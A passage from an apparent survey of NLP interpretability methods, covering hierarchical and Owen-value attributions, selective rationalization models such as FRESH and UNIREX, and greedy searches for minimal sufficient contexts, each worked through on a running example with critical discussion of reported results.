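HEDGE can cut "Loud dogs often" in two places. Cutting after "loud" gives an interaction of 0.62 − 0.10 − 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.20, and cutting after "dogs" gives 0.62 − 0.60 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.02. HEDGE therefore separates "often" first and keeps "loud dogs" together, which matches the constituency parse even though HEDGE doesn't use a parser. As printed, though, the formula picks the lowest interaction, not the one closest to zero. Two words that make each other redundant have a strongly negative interaction, so HEDGE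 would separate them early.

In the word-deletion test on single sentences, HEDGE beat every alternative. With BERT, it lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.479, compared with 0.464 for removing one word at a time. However, this test doesn't show that the hierarchy is useful, because the hierarchy has no influence on the word scores. HEDGE scores each word by giving the classifier that word alone and measuring how far the predicted class leads the runner-up.

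*PE* (2024), which proposes a faster method, criticises HEDGE for ignoring interactions between non-adjacent words and for leaving out linguistic information. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, from the same year as HEDGE, argues instead for extracting the tree from the model without any prior linguistic structure. Its aim is to learn which structure the model uses, and a parser can only supply the structure that linguists expect.

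### MExGen: sentences first, then phrases and words

The methods so far explain a single label or token. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which is designed for summaries and answers based on a long document. MExGen first scores sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores the text again. Keeping the rest of the document in large units reduces the number of model runs. MExGen uses spaCy's dependency parse to find phrases up to a maximum length, so grammar determines the units but not which coalitions of them the method measures.

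MExGen can score the units in three ways. The first removes one unit at a time. The second, L-SHAP, is L-Shapley with a limit on how many units it removes at once. The third, C-LIME, fits a linear model to the effects of removing a few units at a time.

Each needs a number for every shortened document. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the functions that compute this number scalarizers. "Log Prob" is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original output. The other five need only the text of the new output. For example, "BERT" and "Sim" compare the new output's numerical representation with that of the original, while "SUMM" uses a summarisation model to judge how well one text follows from the other.

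The choice of scalarizer can noticeably change the explanation. For DistilBART, a small summarisation model, BERT and Sim gave almost identical rankings of the parts of the document (correlation 0.91), but the correlations between Log Prob and the text-only scalarizers were only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available, because its explanations performed best when evaluated with a different scalarizer.

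Their main test removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with those in the highest-scoring units, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. Larger areas are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Dataset and model | Partition | One unit at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
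| XSUM, Llama 3 8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/DM, Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages. All three versions of MExGen beat Partition in seven of the eight rows, although Partition had at least as many model runs. The simplest version is never more than 2.5 points behind the best. Most of the advantage over Partition therefore seems to come from choosing good units and refining the important ones, and little from measuring combinations of units.

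Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two language models to rank the parts of the document by their influence on the models' own summaries. MExGen's rankings scored higher in every comparison, but the margins varied widely. With Granite 3.3 8B and Log Prob, MExGen's best score on XSUM was 19.0, against 9.5 for the model's own ranking. With the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and a text-only scalarizer, the scores on CNN/DM were 14.1 for MExGen and 13.5 for the model's own ranking.

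In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries. Of these, 57% thought the BERT scalarizer explained the summary better, while 35% thought Log Prob did. More also preferred the BERT scalarizer (64% to 31%). They rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two performed about equally well in the automated tests.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that access to text alone may sometimes be as good as access to probabilities. The study can't establish this, because participants judged how convincing the explanations looked and couldn't see what DistilBART had relied on. Their judgments are evidence about plausibility. In the automated test that used log-probability as its measure, Log Prob did better than BERT, so plausibility and faithfulness can favour different methods.

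### Credit for phrases during training

Two recent methods use Owen values to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually gives a whole response one score, which doesn't show how much each part contributed. SCAR, by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), divides the score among the phrases of the response, using a constituency parse for medium-length texts. Here *v*(*S*) is the reward model's score for a response with only the phrases in *S*. Efficiency matters here because it makes the phrase scores sum to the original score. In sentiment control, summarisation and instruction tuning, models trained with SCAR learned faster and reached higher final rewards than models trained the standard way.

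Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) developed OSPO, a training method for models that write search queries and recommendations. On a fashion search task, OSPO reached 85% on a standard measure of ranking quality in about 400 training steps. GRPO, a common method that gives every token in a response the same credit, took over 800 steps to get close.

Nath and colleagues use "Owen value" to mean a plain average of a phrase's effects over unbroken runs of neighbouring phrases, which differs from the standard definition. For the words of the running example, with the empty set included, this average gives 0.22, 0.37 and 0.02, which sum to 0.61. The formula doesn't guarantee efficiency, although they state that their values satisfy it. This probably does little harm in training, because OSPO rescales the scores before using them. Faster training doesn't show that the scores are accurate,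 since even a rough guide to which phrases helped could be better than giving every token equal credit.

### Do grammatically close words interact more?

Grouping words by grammar makes sense only if the model combines grammatically related words in a way that it doesn't combine others. We can check this by applying the interaction formula to pairs of words. With the third word removed, the interactions in the running example are:

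| Pair | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| loud, dogs | 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.30 + 0.02 | 0.22 |
| dogs, often | 0.34 − 0.30 − 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.04 |
| loud, often | 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.02 + 0.02 | 0.02 |

The weakest interaction is between "loud" and "often", the only pair without a direct link in the dependency tree. They are also the only pair not next to each other, so either grammar or distance could be the reason. A fair test has to compare pairs that are equally far apart.

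In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in masked tokens. They used Wikipedia text cut to 20 tokens and counted the dependency links between each pair of tokens with spaCy. They computed the interaction for the model's whole output instead of one predicted word, averaged it over samples of the other tokens, and took its overall size. This size can't be negative, so the measure doesn't distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that are redundant.

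In both GPT-2 and BERT, interaction fell as the two tokens got further apart in the sentence and as they got further from the token to be predicted. Singhvi and colleagues then held both distances fixed and computed the rank correlation between interaction and the number of dependency links between the two tokens. For GPT-2, all 15 statistically significant correlations were negative, so tokens closer together in the dependency tree interacted more. For BERT, some were negative and some positive.

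Singhvi and colleagues call the relationship in GPT-2 strong, but the correlations range from −0.05 to −0.09, and even the strongest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. An earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), reported the opposite, that interaction followed syntax in BERT but not in GPT-2. It used texts of up to 50 tokens, which may partly explain the change.

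The way interactions are measured can also matter. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema trained models to follow artificial grammars perfectly in order to know which rules an interaction measure should find. Some measures recovered the rules, but only under specific configurations.

Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions were stronger within fixed expressions than between average pairs of words, and strongest in idioms such as "kick the bucket", whose meaning doesn't follow from their separate words. A method that grouped words by meaning might therefore capture interactions that a parse doesn't single out.

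For GPT-2, these results give modest support to grouping directly linked words, as the Owen value can do with phrases. They don't support limiting coalitions by tree level, because directly linked words are always on adjacent levels, so words on the same level are at least two links apart. SyntaxShap tries every combination of words within a level, where these results suggest that interactions are weaker, but never includes a word's dependents when scoring it. In "They kick the bucket", it would score "kick" without ever including "bucket".

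## Training a model to select its own rationale

The methods described so far explain an existing model. Another approach is to build a model that first picks a rationale and then predicts from that rationale alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most later work follows. A selector network reads the whole text and chooses which words to keep, and a predictor network receives only those words and outputs a label or rating. The training data contain texts and their correct labels but no marked rationales, so the selector learns from how well the predictor does.

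### The training objective

The selector's output is a mask *z* with a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each dropped word. For {loud, dogs} in "Loud dogs often", the mask is 1, 1, 0. If *y* is the correct rating, the cost of a mask is

cost(*z*) = (predicted rating − *y*)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their main test. With that setting, the penalty in the middle of a long text is 8λ₁ for a four-word phrase and 20λ₁ for four separate words. For classification, cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, usually replaces the squared error.

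Neural networks learn by following the slope of the cost, but a choice between 0 and 1 has no slope. Lei and colleagues get around this by having the selector give each word a probability of being kept. They draw a few masks at random from these probabilities and estimate the slope as the average of

cost(*z*) × gradient of log *p*(*z*)

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing that mask. Suppose the selector keeps each word of "Loud dogs often" with probability 0.5, and draws {loud, dogs} at a cost of 0.2 and {often} at a cost of 0.9. The update pushes against both masks, but 4.5 times as hard against {often}. The net effect is to make the selector more likely to keep "loud" and "dogs" and less likely to keep "often".

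These estimates are noisy. For faster and more stable training, *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used the same design with Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the 0 or 1 with a weight in between. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the log-odds of keeping a word, divides by a "temperature", and converts the result to this weight. If the probability of keeping a word is 0.7, the log-odds are 0.85. Noise of −0.30 lowers them to 0.55, which gives a weight of 0.63 at a temperature of 1 and 0.996 at a temperature of 0.1. Because the weight changes smoothly, the slope can pass from the predictor back to the selector.

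Lei and colleagues tested their design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% for a model that selected words by attention weight. The figures were 95% and 88% for smell, and 80% and 65% for palate. This is a lenient test of plausibility, since any word in the right sentence counts as correct.

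### What the design guarantees

The predictor receives only the selected words, so it cannot have used any others. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, call this "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole system, because the selector reads every word. A dropped word can still change the prediction by changing which words the selector keeps, and the rationale doesn't explain that choice.

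Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Suppose half of the reviews in a dataset read "The soup was superb" and the other half "The soup was awful". The penalty is 0.10 per kept word, with no penalty for scattered words. Two of the possible solutions are:

| Solution | Kept from positive reviews | Kept from negative reviews | Accuracy | Average penalty |
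|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | superb | awful | 100% | 0.10 |
| Leaking | nothing | the | 100% | 0.05 |

In the leaking solution, the selector classifies the input itself and encodes the label in the mask. The predictor only has to learn that "the" means negative and an empty input means positive. Training favours this solution because it has a lower loss. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never keeps more than one feature.

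Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. When a selector kept one pixel per image, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. To check such results, they train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being kept. EVAL-X can't learn the selector's code, and its accuracy on the same single pixels was 11.4%, about chance. In the soup example, EVAL-X's accuracy would be 50% for the leaking solution and 100% for the informative one.

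REAL-X addresses this by training the selector against a predictor of this independent kind. On the digits, EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate with REAL-X's selections. REAL-X also addresses a second failure, in which the selector uses a feature to decide what to keep and then drops that feature. For example, if a prompt asks about either the smell or the taste of a beer, a selector could use the word "smell" or "taste" to find the right sentence, then pass on only that sentence. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, jointly trained methods kept it in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always kept it. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than two of the three joint methods.

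### FRESH: training the two parts separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score the words.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed length.
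3. Train a new classifier on the kept words alone.

The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale explains the second classifier's predictions. Nothing in the training rewards the selector for encoding the label in its selection. This could still happen by accident, because the scores come from a classifier that takes the whole text as input, and the second classifier will learn any pattern in the selection that tracks the label.

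Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the joint design of Lei and colleagues, using BERT-based models for both. The table gives F1 scores for the best version of each:

| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | Joint design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial findings (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
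| Sentiment of film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH was also more stable. On single sentences, five runs of the joint design that differed only in random seed scored between 0.47 and 0.84, while five such runs of FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

For the human evaluation, Jain and colleagues took 100 texts from each of two tasks. Three crowd workers per text saw only the rationale, guessed the label, and rated how easy the words were to read on a scale from 1 to 5. The results for unbroken spans, with human-marked rationales for comparison, were:

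| Source of rationale | Film reviews: correct | Film reviews: readability | Comprehension: correct | Comprehension: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| FRESH | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| Joint design | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| Random span | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's rationales are reasonably plausible, but comparison with random spans makes this less impressive. In reading comprehension, FRESH's advantage over random spans is four texts out of 100, and the workers were slightly more confident with the random spans. The film reviews average 728 words, so even a random 30% often reveals the verdict. The clearest result is that people prefer unbroken text. When FRESH selected scattered words for the comprehension task, readability fell to 2.50.

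### UNIREX: training for three goals at once

Hiding most of a text from the predictor usually makes it less accurate. In UNIREX, Chan and colleagues let the predictor read everything and add faithfulness and plausibility to its training goals:

total loss = task loss + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × plausibility loss

The comprehensiveness loss is low if removing the selected words makes the correct label much harder to predict, and the sufficiency loss is low if the model can predict the label well from those words alone. Each has a margin beyond which further improvement does not lower the loss. With a margin of 1 and "bark" as the correct label, the comprehensiveness loss in the running example is 0 for {loud, dogs} and 0.97 for {often}. The plausibility loss compares the selector's scores with words that people marked.

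Picking the top-scoring words is again a step without a slope. Chan and colleagues don't try to pass the faithfulness losses through it, so these losses change the predictor and affect the selector only if the two networks share layers. In other words, UNIREX makes rationales faithful largely by changing the model to fit them. Results on film-review sentences show what this can do (higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better):

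| Training | Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | by a gradient-based method | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| UNIREX | random | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| UNIREX | those people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| UNIREX | those people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| UNIREX | by the same gradient-based method | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| UNIREX | by a learned selector with shared layers | 0.302 | 0.113 |

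After UNIREX training, even randomly chosen words scored better on comprehensiveness than words chosen by the gradient-based method on an ordinary model. The predictor may have learned to become less confident whenever words are missing, which would also explain why sufficiency got worse. A high comprehensiveness score from a model trained for comprehensiveness is therefore weak evidence about its selector. The evidence for the learned selector is stronger because it did well on both measures, and accuracy hardly changed (93.7%, against 93.8% with ordinary training).

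Chan and colleagues showed highlighted sentences to five annotators and asked which label the model had predicted. The annotators were right 83.6% of the time with one version of UNIREX, but only 41.2% of the time with a competing method trained on human-marked words. That method's highlights resembled the human ones, but its predictor often chose the wrong label, so the highlights supported an answer the model hadn't given.

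UNIREX's predictor receives the whole text, so there is no longer a guarantee that words outside the rationale had no effect on the prediction. The rationale is again a claim about the model that needs testing.

### Incomplete rationales and similar tokens

Training with cross-entropy approximately maximises the mutual information between the rationale *Z* and the label *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

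*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the rationale, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Liu and colleagues object that maximizing the difference has diminishing returns. In their example, a review says "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", and either half is enough to reveal the sentiment. If the first half raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.95 and adding the second raises it to 0.99, the first half lowers the cross-entropy by 0.64 and the second by only 0.04, so training barely rewards the selector for adding the second half. This is a defect only if a rationale should include everything that supports the label, rather than the smallest sufficient set of words.

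Liu and colleagues propose choosing the words whose internal representation in the predictor has the largest norm, or length. A trained network tends to respond to only some directions in its input. For example, a network that responded only to the first of two coordinates would turn the input (3, 1) into a representation of length 3, and (1, 3) into one of length 1. Words with features that the network has learned should therefore produce longer representations than words it can't use. In experiments on four text datasets and one graph dataset, this objective found better rationales than mutual information and several improved versions of it. Because the norm is computed without the label, a long representation shows that the network responds to the words but not which prediction they support.

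A different problem arises with pretrained models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the words selected from beer reviews with those marked by humans. For smell, the design of Lei and colleagues had an F1 score of 41.8 with a small recurrent network but only 32.0 with BERT. In 31% of test reviews, the BERT version predicted the right label from a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the human-marked words and was at least 40% punctuation and function words. Leakage through the mask would produce this pattern.

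Yuan and colleagues blame the way attention mixes information between words. After many layers, the representation of a comma contains much of the same information as that of "delicious", so the selector can't easily tell them apart. They measured how much token representations vary within a sentence and found a sharp drop in the final layer of BERT and two similar models.

The PLMR method selects words in the middle of the network. The first seven of BERT's twelve layers serve as the selector and drop tokens in stages, and the remaining five serve as the predictor. An extra training loss compares predictions from the rationale with predictions from the full text. With 10% of the words kept, PLMR's F1 score for smell was 64.0, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier BERT-based method. These scores measure agreement with the words people chose, not faithfulness. Whether the dropped words are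 fully excluded from the prediction also depends on what the predictor receives. If it receives the kept tokens' representations from the seventh layer, those already contain information from the dropped words.

### Why generated text is harder

Yuan and colleagues note that their work, like earlier studies, focuses on classification. A classifier has one output per text, so one mask can explain it, but a 100-token response has 100 outputs, each of which may depend on different words. If a model continues "Loud dogs often" with "bark at strangers", {loud, dogs} may be a good rationale for "bark", but "at" depends mainly on "bark". A single mask for the whole response would have to include every word that any token depends on, which for a long summary could be most of the document.

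Training a small classifier on fragments is practical, but a predictor for open-ended text would have to be a language model that can write from fragments, and its rationales would explain that new model instead of the one people use. The selector could also leak the output more easily through its choice of words, because a prefix of 16 words has 65,536 possible masks, enough to give each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary its own code. Searching for a small set of words that is sufficient for an existing model to produce its output avoids training a selector, but takes many runs for each output.

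### A sentence selector for text-only models

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) also uses a trained selector, but for the smaller task of selecting whole sentences from a prompt to explain one chosen sentence of the response. The method, ESCI, needs only the text of the prompts and responses, so it works with closed commercial models.

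It first trains a stand-in for the language model, called an energy-based model. This network doesn't generate text. It assigns a number, the energy, to a prompt and a response, and training makes the energy low for pairs that belong together. For a real pair with energy *E* and mismatched pairs with energies *E*ⱼ, the loss is

−log [ exp(−*E*/τ) / (exp(−*E*/τ) + Σ exp(−*E*ⱼ/τ)) ]

where τ controls how strongly differences in energy count. With τ = 1 and one mismatched pair, the loss is 0.69 if both pairs have the same energy and 0.13 if the real pair's energy is lower by 2. Some mismatched pairs combine the prompt with a response from a person or another model, which teaches the network the target model's style. Others combine parts of a prompt with parts of an unrelated response, which teaches it which sentences go together.

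The selector then learns to choose prompt sentences so that the chosen ones have low energy with the target sentence and the rest have high energy, with a penalty for choosing too many. Because the energy model is trained beforehand, the two networks are unlikely to learn to pass information through which sentences are chosen rather than what they say. But low energy only indicates that sentences fit together, and a prompt sentence can fit the response without having influenced it.

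In the main test, language models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues define sufficiency as how much of the target sentence's content survives when the language model receives only the selected sentences, so higher is better. Comprehensiveness is how much survives when those sentences are removed, so lower is better. Both scales run in the opposite direction to those in the earlier sections, which measure drops. The "gap" is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. In the table below, a separate model judged whether the new biography still implied the target sentence:

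| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: sufficiency | Llama 3.1 8B: comprehensiveness | Llama 3.1 8B: gap | Gemma 2 9B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Matching similar wording | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model's own ranking | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI beats the models' explanations of their own output, but on this measure it does so only for Llama. LIME is slightly better than ESCI for both models. ESCI makes 20,000 calls to the language model during training and none afterwards, while LIME makes about 1,000 for each prompt, so ESCI needs fewer calls in total after about 20 prompts. But ESCI's trained networks are specific to one task, and a new task would require more training.

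Two other measures favour simple text matching. When Rezaee and colleagues used the log-probability of the target sentence, text matching had a gap of 0.725 for Llama, compared with 0.124 for ESCI. They attribute this to surface overlap. But a model that writes a biography from a list of facts probably copies much of its wording, so the matching sentences may well be the ones it used.

The comparison also doesn't control for how many sentences each method selects, and longer selections have an advantage here, as they do with the original measures. The random baseline usually selects very few sentences, which probably accounts for much of its negative gap. Selection length could also explain some of the differences between the other methods.

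## Searching for the smallest set of words that is enough

Instead of training a selector, Vafa and colleagues start from an existing model and search for a separate rationale for each word it predicts. They define the best rationale as the smallest subset of the context from which the model still predicts the same next word. If *ŷ* is the word the model predicts from the full context, the task is to

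minimise |*S*| subject to argmax *p*(*y* | *S*) = *ŷ*

Here |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and argmax is the most likely next word when the model receives only those words. If several sets tie for smallest, any of them is acceptable.

In the running example, the solution is {loud, dogs}. The condition requires only that the predicted word remain the most probable. If its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.20, the smaller set is still enough as long as every other word has a probability below 0.20.

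### Why the search is hard

An exhaustive search tries each word alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, until one set gives the right prediction. If the context has 100 words and the smallest rationale has six, this can take almost 1.3 billion runs of the model.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of words is NP-hard, as Vafa and colleagues point out. A method that always did it quickly would also quickly solve a large class of well-known problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This is because a network could make its original prediction only when it receives every word or when the pattern of kept and missing words satisfies a complicated logical formula. Such a network has a rationale shorter than the full text only if a pattern with at least one missing word satisfies the formula, and finding such a pattern is a standard NP-hard problem.

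*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard for a common type of neural network when a fixed value replaces each missing feature. With *n* features, even guaranteeing a set within a factor of *n*^(1 − ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard, for any ε above zero. Returning the whole text is always within a factor of *n*, so no fast method can guarantee much better than that unless P = NP.

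The difficulty comes from interactions between features. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies a stricter version of the problem, in which the chosen features must guarantee the prediction whatever values the others take. For a perceptron, which only adds up weighted features, an algorithm can rank the features by importance and add them in that order until the set is enough. The problem is NP-hard even for decision trees.

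These are all worst-case results, so a simple method may still do well on ordinary text, but without a general guarantee. Greedy algorithms, which take whichever step looks best at the moment, have guarantees for some selection problems where the gains follow a regular pattern, such as each item adding less as the set grows. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that explanations of single predictions need not follow such a pattern. The running example doesn't follow one either, since "loud" adds more to {dogs} than to the empty set, while "often" adds less to {loud, dogs} than to {dogs}.

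### Adding one word at a time

Vafa and colleagues call their algorithm greedy rationalization. It starts with an empty set and tries adding each word in turn. It keeps the word that gives the original prediction the highest probability, then repeats this with the remaining words. It stops when the original prediction is the model's most likely word.

| Step | Probability of "bark" after adding each word | Word kept |
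|---|---|---|
| 1 | loud 0.10, dogs 0.30, often 0.02 | dogs |
| 2 | loud 0.60, often 0.34 | loud |

After the second step, the probability of "bark" is above 0.5, so the algorithm stops at {loud, dogs}. For the context of 100 words, finding six words this way takes 585 runs instead of 1.3 billion. Each run is also short because it uses only the words chosen so far and one candidate. On GPT-2 Large, a search took 0.30 seconds on average, compared with 1.22 seconds when the model processed the full context with the other words masked. Exhaustive search took more than a minute, even though Vafa and colleagues timed it only on examples with small rationales.

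In practice, Vafa and colleagues always start the algorithm with the last token instead of an empty set, because a transformer predicts the next word from its internal representation of that token. This changes the answer in the running example. Starting from "often", the algorithm adds "dogs" (0.34) and then "loud" (0.62), and returns the whole prefix. Since the last word is always included, finding it in such a rationale is no evidence that it mattered.

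Greedy rationalization can also return more words than needed when words help only in combination. Suppose the context contains "opposite", "hot" and an irrelevant "the", and a model predicts "cold" with probability 0.60 when given both "opposite" and "hot", and 0.02 otherwise. Each word alone gives 0.02, so the first step is a three-way tie. If the algorithm picks "the", it will then add the other two and return three words where two are enough. If "the" alone gives 0.03 instead, the algorithm always picks it first and makes this mistake every time. Checking at the end whether any word can be removed would fix this, but greedy rationalization never removes a word.

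### Training the model to handle missing words

Ideally, the probability of "bark" given only "dogs" would be an average over all the plausible ways to fill the gaps. There are far too many to average over, so the search gives the model the incomplete context instead. Ordinary models aren't trained on contexts with missing words. For example, when Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 the single word "the" at any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

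They also studied the problem in an artificial language where the right answer is known. Each sequence has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. A model that has seen only three digits, all of them 1, should give 1 a probability of about 0.79 as the final token. A model trained with random digits missing reflected this kind of uncertainty, while a normally trained model did not, and the two did equally well on complete sequences.

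In this kind of training, called word dropout, the model is trained to predict each word from a random subset of the words before it. If every subset of GPT-2's 1,024-token context were equally likely, 99% would contain between 464 and 560 tokens, and the model would almost never train on the short sets that make good rationales. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the full context half the time, and otherwise drew a size at random and then a random subset of that size.

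Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large in this way took 15 hours on one graphics processor, and the repeated "the" went away. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, fell from 18.3 to 17.1, probably because the test text resembled the fine-tuning text. Bassan, Eliav and Gur object that random masking gives no guidance on which words to hide or how many, so it may hide critical ones and make the model worse. The drop in perplexity suggests that it did not make the model worse here.

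However, the rationales now explain the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different words than the original even if it is equally accurate. Someone who wants to explain a closed model usually can't retrain it with words hidden, so they have to either search for rationales using inputs the original model handles badly or explain a different model. On the analogy test below, greedy rationales from the original GPT-2 averaged 13.1 tokens, compared with 7.1 from the fine-tuned model.

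### Tests on analogies, stories and translations

The first test used 175 short passages built from pairs of related words. In one template, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a terrifying dream in an aside, and then says "I was staying in the capital," which GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo" whether or not the aside is included. A good rationale should therefore contain "Japan" and nothing from the aside. Vafa and colleagues compared greedy rationalization with six methods based on gradients or attention. Each of the six ranked the words once and then added them in order until the model made the right prediction.

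| Method | Average length in tokens | Length relative to the smallest set | Rationales free of distractor words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |

The other three baselines produced even longer rationales. Every method included the related word, such as "Japan", at least 99% of the time, so the methods differed in how many other tokens they included. The comparison with the smallest set comes from the 40 examples where exhaustive search found a rationale of six tokens or fewer, and greedy search may do worse on harder ones. And 57% of the greedy rationales still contained part of the aside.

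The second test used Lambada, a collection of story passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. One volunteer ranked the 15 most useful words in a passage. Another saw them one at a time and guessed the last word after each. The words revealed up to the first correct guess became the human rationale, which averaged 6.0 words. Across 107 passages, the greedy rationales overlapped with the human ones at an F1 score of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for averaged attention, the best baseline.

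Most of this advantage seems to come from stopping earlier. The greedy rationales had 17.9 tokens on average and the averaged-attention ones 48.7. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the first five tokens from each method, averaged attention agreed better with people.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation from German to English. On 500 sentences in which people had linked each English word to its German source, greedy rationales had an F1 score of 0.24, and the best baseline had 0.16. But the first German word that greedy search chose was correct 64% of the time, slightly less than the 66% for averaged attention. In another translation test, they joined pairs of unrelated sentences and counted how many words from one appeared in rationales for the other. On average, greedy rationales contained 0.12 German and 0.12 English words from the wrong sentence, compared with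 0.40 and 0.44 for gradient norms, the best baseline.

The baselines included neither a Shapley method nor the simpler method of removing one word at a time. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a search finds shorter rationales than adding words in order of their Shapley values, with the same stopping rule.

### How much recent text is enough

The analogies and the Lambada passages depend on distant words by design. To see how much context ordinary text requires, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much simpler search in *Short-Context Dominance*. They considered only unbroken runs of text that end just before the predicted word, so a context of *n* tokens has *n* candidates instead of 2 to the power *n*. They started with the last 32 tokens and lengthened the run until the model predicted the actual next word with a lead of at least 0.2 over the runner-up.

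For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of predictions in long documents such as government reports and book chapters. These figures cover only words that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text.

The smallest sufficient subset can be smaller than the shortest sufficient run of words ending just before the prediction, but never larger. To predict "bark" after "Loud dogs often", such a run must include all three words, while a search that can skip "often" needs only "Loud dogs". Vakilian and colleagues found that the model needed more context when all the next-word probabilities had to stay close to their original values than when only the top prediction had to stay the same. Under their strictest threshold, many predictions in shorter texts needed nearly the whole text.

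### Deleting words from a prompt

A search can also start from the full text and delete words. In the running example, deleting "often" leaves the probability of "bark" at 0.60, and deleting either of the remaining words takes it below 0.5, so the search ends at {loud, dogs}. Deletion also avoids the mistake with "opposite" and "hot", because removing "the" does not lower the probability of the answer.

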